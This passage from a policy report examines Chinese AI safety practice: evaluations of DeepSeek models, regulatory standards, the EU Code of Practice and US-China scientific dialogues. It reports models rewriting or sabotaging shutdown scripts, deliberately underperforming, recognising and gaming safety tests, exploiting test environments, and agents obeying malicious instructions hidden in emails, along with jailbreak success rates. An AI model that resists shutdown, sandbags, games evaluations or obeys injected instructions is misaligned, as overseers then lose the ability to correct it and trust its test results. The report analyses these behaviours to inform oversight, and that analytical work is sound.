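| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but is not the strongest model tested on hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Hides its attempts less well than its predecessor, and avoids harmful persuasion more often, though clearly less often than other models |
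| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods |

The model was substantially safer overall than its predecessor, but it manipulated less partly because it had become less able to. A model that becomes worse at hiding what it is doing is less dangerous, but its developer may not have adopted any safety technique.

### Results with and without guardrails

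Concordia AI also tested how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. That loss has to be weighed against the 18 to 47 points gained from guardrails.

Suppose a model scores 90 when people make dangerous requests openly. If an adaptive attack lowers the score by 50 points and guardrails restore 30, the model scores 70 on the developer's website and 40 in a downloaded copy without them. Someone who saw only the 90 would think the model much safer than it is. In the actual tests, the guardrails' smallest gain was less than half the smallest loss, so in at least one area they did not make up for the whole loss. They helped most with biological risks, perhaps because a filter can recognise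 a dangerous question about a pathogen more easily than a dangerous piece of code.

With guardrails on, DeepSeek's model did at least as well as comparable open-weight models. This is fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek has effective safeguards on its own service.

Even the results without guardrails may understate what a determined attacker could do. Concordia AI used black-box testing, which means it sent prompts to the model and read the answers. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing. Testing a model retrained this way would better measure how well DeepSeek's safety training holds up in downloaded copies.

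Guardrails reduced how often the model rewrote its shutdown script from 40% to 12% of relevant cases, but they may have blocked its actions without changing its tendency to avoid shutdown. A company that relied on them would need them to work every time the model had access to its own controls.

Other open-weight models raise similar concerns. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai laboratory linked to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early, measurable signs of the abilities needed for loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, written by Wagner and Lindblad, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

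The decision rule for adoption helps explain the difference. A company benefits from teaching its model to refuse dangerous requests, because Chinese regulators already check for refusals and business customers want them. It benefits much less from ensuring that the model never interferes with its own shutdown, at least until an incident frightens those customers.

### American government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested Chinese models, and its interests differ from Concordia AI's. It is part of the US Commerce Department, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration asked CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, so CAISI's reports cover political content as well as security.

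CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to a Just Security article. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The article calls the safeguards of Chinese models consistently weak and argues for restricting the models, so it presumably cites the most striking result, but the gap is large.

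CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The testers also hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents using American frontier models.

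CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights on its own servers. This is the right way to measure the danger from downloaded copies, but it leaves out any guardrails on DeepSeek's own service. An American model tested through its developer's API may have guardrails on the server. A comparison of the two then reflects how the companies distribute their models as well as how they trained them. CAISI also compared DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which is a fairer comparison.

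CAISI and Concordia AI tested different DeepSeek models more than a year apart, so their scores can't show whether DeepSeek improved in between. But both found that a DeepSeek model without guardrails is easy to jailbreak. This finding is probably right, because CAISI, an American government agency, had a reason to report it, while Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation working for DeepSeek, had a reason to play it down.

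### Models that recognise tests

All these results are harder to interpret if a model can detect when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The model might behave well because it has detected the test, and behave differently in the same situation with a real customer.

Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. It used a test developed by Anthropic that places a model in a fictional situation threatening its goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months the Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to nearly matching American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. Anthropic's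 Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% for evaluation awareness. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 also recognised the test, and the findings raise questions about whether such tests are valid.

Neo Research attributes the change to a general improvement in the models' abilities. If that is right, nobody has to teach a model to recognise tests, and the problem will get worse in every country as models improve.

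Evaluation awareness can make a new model look safer than its predecessor even if its safety training is no better. Suppose an old model recognises 10% of tests and a new one 60%. Suppose also that both behave perfectly when they recognise a test and badly half the time when they don't. The old model behaves badly in 45% of tests and the new one in 20%. The developer appears to have cut the problem by more than half, but in real use both models behave badly half the time.

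Concordia AI warns about the shutdown result because it found in its logs that DeepSeek's model often recognised some of the tests, including that one. The true shutdown rate could be higher than 40% if the model behaved better when it suspected a test, or lower if it treated the scenario as a puzzle and rewrote the script to solve it. The model also sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, which can raise its ability scores and is worrying in itself.

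Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, matters less in tests of whether a model will provide dangerous information. A model that answers 94% of malicious requests has provided that information whether or not it detected the test. Refusals are less reliable evidence, because the model might not refuse outside the test.

### Tracing a result to its cause

Outside tests are most useful for checking whether a developer kept a promise. In December 2024, DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry commitments, which include a promise to red-team models. It released R1-0528 the following May, and CAISI then found that a common jailbreak worked nearly every time. Red-teaming would almost certainly have revealed this, so either DeepSeek did not test the model properly or it knew about the weakness and released the model anyway. DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement makes the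 second explanation more likely, because it reports that the company's own tests of R1 had also found that jailbreaks greatly increased harmful answers. DeepSeek may have used safety research but not let the results stop a release.

Tests can also help identify which technique a developer used, at least for an open-weight model. Suppose two models refuse to explain how to make a pathogen. One developer removed the information from the training data, and the other only taught the model to refuse. If an evaluator briefly retrained both models to stop refusing, the one that had only learned to refuse would soon answer correctly, while the filtered one would still lack the knowledge, as *Deep Ignorance* found for filtered models.

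Even if a test showed which technique a developer used, it would not show where the developer learned it. DeepSeek's model would refuse requests in the same way whether the company learned to train refusals from an American paper, from a Chinese competitor or by trial and error.

One of the tests that DeepSeek's model often recognised is called Agentic-Misalignment, which is also the name of a test that Anthropic published in 2025. Concordia AI, working for DeepSeek, therefore appears to have tested the model with an American competitor's test. It could do so without Anthropic's help because the test was public.

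## Technical standards and regulation

No rule made DeepSeek commission Concordia AI's evaluation, but standards bodies and regulators can turn a voluntary practice like this into an obligation.

### From proposal to certificate

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, write international AI standards together through SC 42, a subcommittee of their joint technical committee. SC 42's members are national standards bodies. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and covers how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. A practice goes through five stages to get into such a standard and then into national use.

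1. **Proposal.** A national body suggests a new standard. The other members vote on whether to start, and several of them have to offer experts.
2. **Committee work.** The experts, many of whom work for companies, write drafts, and the national bodies comment on them.
3. **Vote.** Each country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
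4. **National adoption.** A country can publish the text as its own standard, with or without changes.
5. **Certification or citation in law.** An independent auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, and customers can ask for the certificate. Legislators can also refer to the standard in a law.

If 32 participating members vote, at least nine must vote against a draft to stop it. Neither the United States nor China can block a draft alone, so each has to persuade other countries.

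China has taken part in SC 42 since the subcommittee's first meeting, held in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and the subcommittee's first chair worked for Huawei at the time. In 2024 China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a national standard, GB/T 45081. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an auditor had certified it against ISO/IEC 42001, and Chinese cloud companies advertise the same certificate. The subcommittee's vocabulary has also spread. For example, Yang Qiongqian's slides on the safety of AI agents use the definition of an agent from another SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 22989.

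The Chinese text certainly came from ISO/IEC 42001, and the origin of a safety practice is rarely this clear. But ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so it specifies little about how safe a model has to be. It requires a company to write an AI policy, assess risks, make someone responsible for them, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company can leave out any of them if it can justify doing so.

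The auditor checks that a company assessed its risks and acted on the results, but companies can assess different risks. One company's assessment might cover biased answers and leaks of customer data, while another's also covers help with biological weapons, and both could get the certificate. The auditor does not try to jailbreak the model, so a company could hold the certificate and still release a model as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's R1-0528.

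European standards bodies are writing a quality-management standard for the EU's AI Act, separate from ISO/IEC 42001. The ISO/IEC standard lets an organisation judge risks against its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to prevent harm to people's health, safety and rights.

### Three versions of TC260's framework

In China, TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version pairs risks with countermeasures. The Cyberspace Administration guides the work, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write version 3.0.

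| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One sentence about the future | A governing principle, with emergency stops | The same principle, plus cases that have already happened |
| AI agents | No separate category | No separate category | Their own risk category and appendix |
| Open-weight models | Flaws can spread to models built on them | Criminals can train malicious versions | Safeguards can be removed, and developers cannot update every copy |
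| Levels of risk | None | Five | Graded by setting, intelligence and scale of use |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already included loss of control, but only in one sentence at the end of its list of risks, under ethics. That sentence describes AI that might copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". Six months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing had named autonomous replication as a red line.

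Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle. It also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version added a scale of risk from low to extremely serious. But TC260 still treated loss of control as a future possibility. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) quotes a passage in which TC260 says that sudden leaps in intelligence "cannot be excluded".

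By version 3.0, TC260 was citing industry reports of incidents in which models changed or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. The reports also describe models that noticed they were being tested and did worse on purpose, or that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

Some of these reports very probably came from abroad. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British evaluator, reported that one of Anthropic's models had deliberately underperformed on a test. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. TC260 names neither the models nor the researchers, but it does mention a shutdown script. That is an arbitrary detail of one experimental design, and a Chinese committee that had arrived at the same concern independently would have had no particular reason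 to mention it. If the source was Palisade, its finding took about 16 months to reach an official Chinese document.

Version 3.0 also treats agents as a separate danger. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, misunderstand its goal, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on false information planted in its memory. In a China Central Television interview reproduced by 陈, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks came at the end of 2025. By his dating, TC260 responded within about nine months.

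TC260 seems to have been early to recommend filtering dangerous material out of training data. Version 1.0 told developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. OpenAI had disclosed similar filtering for GPT-4o only a month before, which left little time for a committee to copy it, and *Deep Ignorance* appeared almost a year later. When Moonshot and Tencent removed hacking material in 2026, they could have been extending advice from their own standards body, although that advice did not mention hacking.

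### How a voluntary framework gains force

Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. Its influence comes partly from its role as what Wen describes as a yardstick for regulators, and partly from the standards TC260 develops to implement it. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary one from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster.

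The Cyberspace Administration may prefer this route to legislation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the agency did not rush to issue new binding laws after its generative AI rules, and argues that the agency kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. Companies also help write these texts. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, whose engineers can bring in foreign methods they already use or argue against expensive ones.

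Enforcement is less developed, in part because some safety measures cannot yet be routinely tested. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, whose state research institute worked on version 3.0, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, says in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails.

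### What "safety" means in China

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Chinese officials use it for preventing loss of control, protecting computers from hackers and keeping forbidden political content offline. An American and a Chinese developer could therefore both promise "AI safety" and mean different things.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese official and company documents, coded line by line in the original languages. It left out international declarations to capture what each country says at home. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on some, such as users not being told enough about a system. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and wrote that "China cares about the same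 safety risks as us."

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, quotes Clark's remark as an example of wishful thinking. It argues that Chinese standards put the political security of the Communist Party first, and that ten of the seventeen companies behind the December 2024 safety commitments had input into one of those standards. On this reading, the companies' promise to red-team their models is largely a promise to check them for political mistakes.

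Both sides' evidence is slightly out of date. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, before the first TC260 framework, and relied partly on an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked. The China Media Project wrote in 2025, before version 2.0 of the framework. The vocabulary is also unsettled, as Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. The tests that Chinese companies have to run would be better evidence for settling the argument.

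### The tests that Chinese companies have to pass

The main standard for registering a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration is GB/T 45654, published in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The T marks it as recommended, but regulators use it in registration, so companies have little choice but to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu helped draft it.

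The standard lists 31 risks in five categories.

| Category | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 |
| Discrimination | 9 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 |

The first category covers undermining national unity and harming the state's image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography. Most of the other 23 risks would look familiar to a Western regulator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the standard's February 2024 predecessor also mixed internationally recognised risks with others specific to China's censored internet.

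None of the categories covers a model's dangerous abilities, although a question about building a bomb would probably count as terrorism. The standard's 2024 predecessor advised developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but didn't require a test for either.

Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. Companies must also sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" material.

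A test for severe risks needs a separate limit for each one, because an average of 90% suits frequent, minor errors much better than rare, catastrophic ones. If an evaluator spread the questions evenly over the 31 risks, a model could fail every question on three of them and still score 90.3%. Even if China added biological weapons as a 32nd risk, a model that answered every question about them instead of refusing could pass with 96.9% if it made no other mistakes.

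The China Media Project also examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard had helped to write. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research counts as possible extremism. The project then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models praised government policy and named no programmes, while Alibaba's named some. The project reached DeepSeek's model through another company's service, so the model's answer probably came from training built into its weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. Foreign companies that download the model would get that training too.

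China's industry ministry is backing a second set of tests. In July 2026 a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated tools will test models with unusual inputs and attempted jailbreaks, and people will check the process.

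The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654, which the research centre helped draft, has the same numbers of risks and categories, so the benchmark almost certainly uses the same list. The jailbreak tests could still help with severe risks, because a model that resists attempts to extract banned political content may also be harder to trick into explaining how to make a pathogen. But the published plan does not mention measuring hacking ability or loss of control.

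The China Media Project is therefore right about the tests that companies have to pass, but officials and companies in both countries do worry about many of the same dangers, as Siddiqui and colleagues argue. Version 3.0 strengthens their case because it describes specific behaviours, such as a model disabling its shutdown script, that mean the same thing in either language. China does not yet make companies test for these behaviours, so a Chinese developer that does so today goes beyond what registration requires.

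Content rules may make that step easier. A company that already employs people to write test questions, filter data and train classifiers can give the same people a list of dangerous biology topics. It would still need biologists to judge the answers. It would also need different methods for loss of control, which depends more on what a model does over a long task than on any single answer.

### The European route

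The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Obligations for these models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. Its safety chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to the most advanced models (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition). Signatories promise to identify and analyse severe risks, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release, and report serious incidents. They also promise to use their risk analysis to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. Keeping that last promise when it was expensive would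 be the fifth level of adoption.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

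Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025. The Commission's current list has 21, plus xAI, and several of the smaller initial signatories are no longer on it.

| Position on the Code | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all of it | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu |

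Meta said that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers have not signed, and TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies. A company that does not sign still has to show the AI Office that it meets the Act's requirements. DeepSeek's policy uses some of the Code's vocabulary, which may help it show this, but a policy cannot replace a report on a particular model. No Chinese developer has publicly shown that it complies, but reports to the AI Office can be confidential, so one may have done so privately.

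Market access gives Europe less influence over a company that earns little there. Suppose a Chinese start-up has a worldwide turnover of €200 million. The maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than three per cent of its turnover (€6 million). If the company makes €5 million a year from European customers and compliance would cost €8 million, it would do better to stop selling in Europe. A company making €500 million there would comply.

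Open weights weaken the incentive further. A European business can download a Chinese model and run it on its own servers without paying the developer. The developer may still count as having placed the model on the market, but it has little European revenue to lose. Open-weight developers also have one lighter obligation under the Code, since they have to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them.

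Europe has had more success with a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, just before the Act's labelling rules took effect. The signatories include Meta and Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker. Lenovo signed both the section for companies that build AI systems and the one for companies that use them. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

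Lenovo has good reasons to be the exception. It sells computers all over Europe, so losing access to that market would cost it a great deal. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, so Lenovo had to label its output at home anyway, and complying in Europe added little cost. China's rule took effect almost a year before Europe's, but legislators in both places had been working on labels for years, so it is hard to say who influenced whom. Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law professor quoted by Jiang, calls China's approach to labelling consistent with those of the EU and the United States.

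### Standards and the speed of model releases

ISO says an international standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. China issues standards more quickly, but its AI developers still move much faster.

| Document or model | Interval |
|---|---|
| Typical ISO standard, proposal to publication | About 36 months |
| GB/T 45654, from the February 2024 document to taking effect | 20 months |
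| TC260's framework, between versions | 12 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, between the April and August 2026 versions | Under 4 months |

SemiAnalysis's audit covered 857 Chinese models, or about 12.5 a month. At that rate, the nine companies would have released about 250 models in the time GB/T 45654 took to come into force. When drafting began, most of those models answered questions. By the time regulators applied the standard, developers were selling agents that could write and run their own code. Testing an agent with a bank of 2,000 questions reveals little about how it would use a company's passwords.

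CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the strictest parts of GB/T 45654 while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. If every version needed a new month-long assessment, waiting for results would take up a quarter of the time between DeepSeek's two releases.

So far, the documents that keep up with the technology have the least legal force. TC260 could add agents to its framework within a year because nobody has to obey it. A binding rule can also keep up, though, if it fixes the duty to test and leaves the contents of the test open. GB/T 45654 requires companies to update their questions every month, and the Code calls for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework without specifying the tests. A Chinese regulator could likewise add the dangers in version 3.0 to the required question bank without waiting for a new national standard.

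## Contact between American and Chinese scientists

Several experts who advise the Chinese government on AI also meet regularly with Western scientists to discuss its risks. Their main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a track-two dialogue, in which experts from rival states meet unofficially and have no authority to negotiate. As with the Pugwash conferences, the effects of these meetings are much harder to find out than who attended.

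### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists founded IDAIS in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal research institute Mila, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises the meetings, and participants have signed a joint statement at each one. There had been five meetings by June 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

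At their first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists called for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* gives the text of their statement.

In Beijing the following March, the scientists proposed red lines for AI in the IDAIS statement. One rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without people's explicit approval and participation. The others cover seeking power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving developers. On the second day, the participants presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by FAR.AI,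 a nonprofit that supported the meeting, reports that the officials were enthusiastic. Their enthusiasm did not commit them to anything, but the meeting shows that the scientists had access to senior officials and company heads.

American and Chinese scientists turned to enforcement at a meeting in Venice in September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists governance experts from both countries among the participants, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins. The participants proposed preparing for AI emergencies, requiring developers to show that their models are safe, and funding independent research on verification. IDAIS (2024) also urged governments to support AI safety institutes. Another proposal, reported in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, was to make market access conditional on compliance.

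The statement from the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was more urgent than earlier ones, which had treated loss of control mostly as a future problem. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some current systems could already undermine their developers' safety efforts and tended to do so. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, they included Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun; and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. These signatories could take the ideas directly to people who train models.

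By the time the group met in London in April 2026, hacking had become its main concern. The signatories predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The full statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), advises developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biological knowledge from the training data and to delay releases when a model's hacking ability passes an agreed threshold. The signatories wanted a legal compact to require testing and delays because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

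### Which proposals reached policy

Several of these ideas later appeared in government or company documents, but most of them also had an earlier source.

| IDAIS proposal | Similar later step | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not copy itself without approval (Beijing, March 2024) | TC260's framework mentions AI copying itself (September 2024) | Evaluators tested GPT-4 for this ability before its release in March 2023 |
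| Governments should support AI safety institutes (Venice, September 2024) | China launches CnAISDA (February 2025) | Britain and the United States announced institutes in November 2023 |
| Governments should prepare for AI emergencies (Venice, September 2024) | China's leaders call for warning and emergency response systems (April 2025) | The Communist Party discussed AI safety alongside pandemics in July 2024 |
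| Developers should filter dangerous biological data (London, April 2026) | Moonshot and Tencent limit hacking material (autumn 2026) | TC260 advised developers to exclude data on weapons in 2024 |

The Beijing red lines are the most likely case of influence on a developer. Version 1.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory covers AI that copies itself, does AI research without adequate control, deceives people, helps with cyberattacks or helps with biological and chemical weapons. Four of the five Beijing red lines therefore have a close counterpart in it, and only power-seeking has no separate heading. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement within days of the framework's release, so Concordia AI knew the scientists' work. DeepSeek's 2026 policy refers to a later version of the same framework, which makes the dialogues a plausible indirect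 source for part of that policy. Yao and Zhang helped propose the red lines, so the idea was a joint one rather than a Western one that China imported.

The London proposals had less visible effect. By September 2026, the United States was reviewing new models before release, but the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes the review as nominally voluntary, whereas the signatories had asked for a legal requirement. American officials also had a more obvious reason than the proposals to want a review, because new models had become very good at hacking.

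### Joint scientific documents

Scientists from the two countries have also worked together on long technical documents. The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the countries at Britain's 2023 AI summit, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel, while more than 100 independent experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). China's Zeng Yi sat on the panel for the 2025 edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

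The Singapore Consensus deals with what researchers should work on next. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14 people. Five work at Chinese institutions, including Tse and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, Chris Meserole, is from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading American developers. Contributors came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and CAICT, the Chinese state research institute that helps run the industry's safety commitments. All of them took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers to anything.

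These documents can help a rival adopt safety research even if no government acts on them. An engineer in Hangzhou who wants to know whether data filtering works can read an assessment that both Chinese and American experts accepted, instead of deciding whether to trust an American company's paper. But the three documents reach similar conclusions partly because some of the same people worked on all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it seems. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang founded IDAIS, are on the Singapore steering committee, and worked on the International AI Safety Report.

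### How China got a safety institute

The best-documented case of influence is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. It focuses on four people with contacts both abroad and in government.

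| Person | Contacts abroad | Access to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Co-founded IDAIS | Received a public letter of praise from President Xi |
| Xue Lan | Signed IDAIS statements, and heads a master's programme with mostly foreign students | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Fu Ying | Leads a centre that holds talks on AI and national security with American think tanks | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
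| Zeng Yi | Served on a UN advisory body on AI | Sits on a national AI governance committee |

Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, before these foreign meetings. Foreign contact gave them a model to copy, the national AI safety institute. Britain and the United States announced theirs at the 2023 summit, which Chinese officials and scientists attended. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese members of an AI safety panel responded to comments by a fellow panellist, the American physicist Max Tegmark, by saying they would like China to have an institute too.

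In July the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Several Chinese groups then seemed to compete to become the national institute, and some put up websites. At the United Nations in September, Zeng showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA launched in Paris the following February under almost the same Chinese name.

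The interviews and documents establish this sequence well, and they make it very likely that the founders wanted an institution through which China could join the foreign discussion. They offer much less evidence of why China's leaders agreed. Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted a place in international talks, and they quote no official who credits a foreign scientist or an IDAIS statement. Ten jurisdictions had launched institutes by the time of the Paris summit, so China might have created one to avoid being left out, even if Yao had never met Bengio.

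CnAISDA also did not copy the most expensive part of the foreign institutes, a funded staff that tests models. The British institute had more than 100 staff and an annual budget of £50 million when it launched, and it tested advanced models. In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget, and it did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

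At an event in Shanghai that July, Huo Fupeng, an official at China's main economic planning agency, publicly confirmed that the association had government support. The association also presented a revised version of the Chinese industry commitments there. Concordia AI reports that five more companies had signed, for a total of 22, and that signatories now promised to take part in international exchanges on managing risk. The commitments' website also described 43 ways in which companies were carrying out their promises, but too generally to show what any one company did, so the commitments still count as a promise by the levels used for developers.

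### What reached China's leaders

Foreign scientists have occasionally met senior Chinese officials. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google partly to warn about AI, met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the Party's 24-member top body. Yao also attended. Hinton probably raised the risk of losing control of AI, since it was his main topic in public that week, but the official accounts do not mention specific risks.

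The Chinese engineer Zheng Nanning had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier, in April, and the official summary called for systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". In July Zheng warned publicly that AI able to improve itself could exceed human control. He was not one of the four people at the centre of the Carnegie account, so the leadership may have heard the argument without help from CnAISDA.

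President Xi Jinping used very similar language at the World AI Conference in July 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as calling for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI is an American group that campaigns for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to pick encouraging quotations. DigiChina's *Forum* confirms that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but doubts that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term. An essay published the day before the speech in the Party's main theory journal seemed to define human control more widely, to include people keeping their own judgement and power as they come to rely on AI. A government worried about this wider loss of control could focus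 on how people use chatbots and never require tests of whether a model resists shutdown.

Xi told Trump in September 2026 that AI must always remain "under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that this closely matched speeches at the UN Security Council a day earlier, including one by Bengio. But Xi could have used the phrase without borrowing it from them, because a committee that Xue chaired had used it in ethical norms for the Ministry of Science and Technology in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting.

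### Concordia AI as an intermediary

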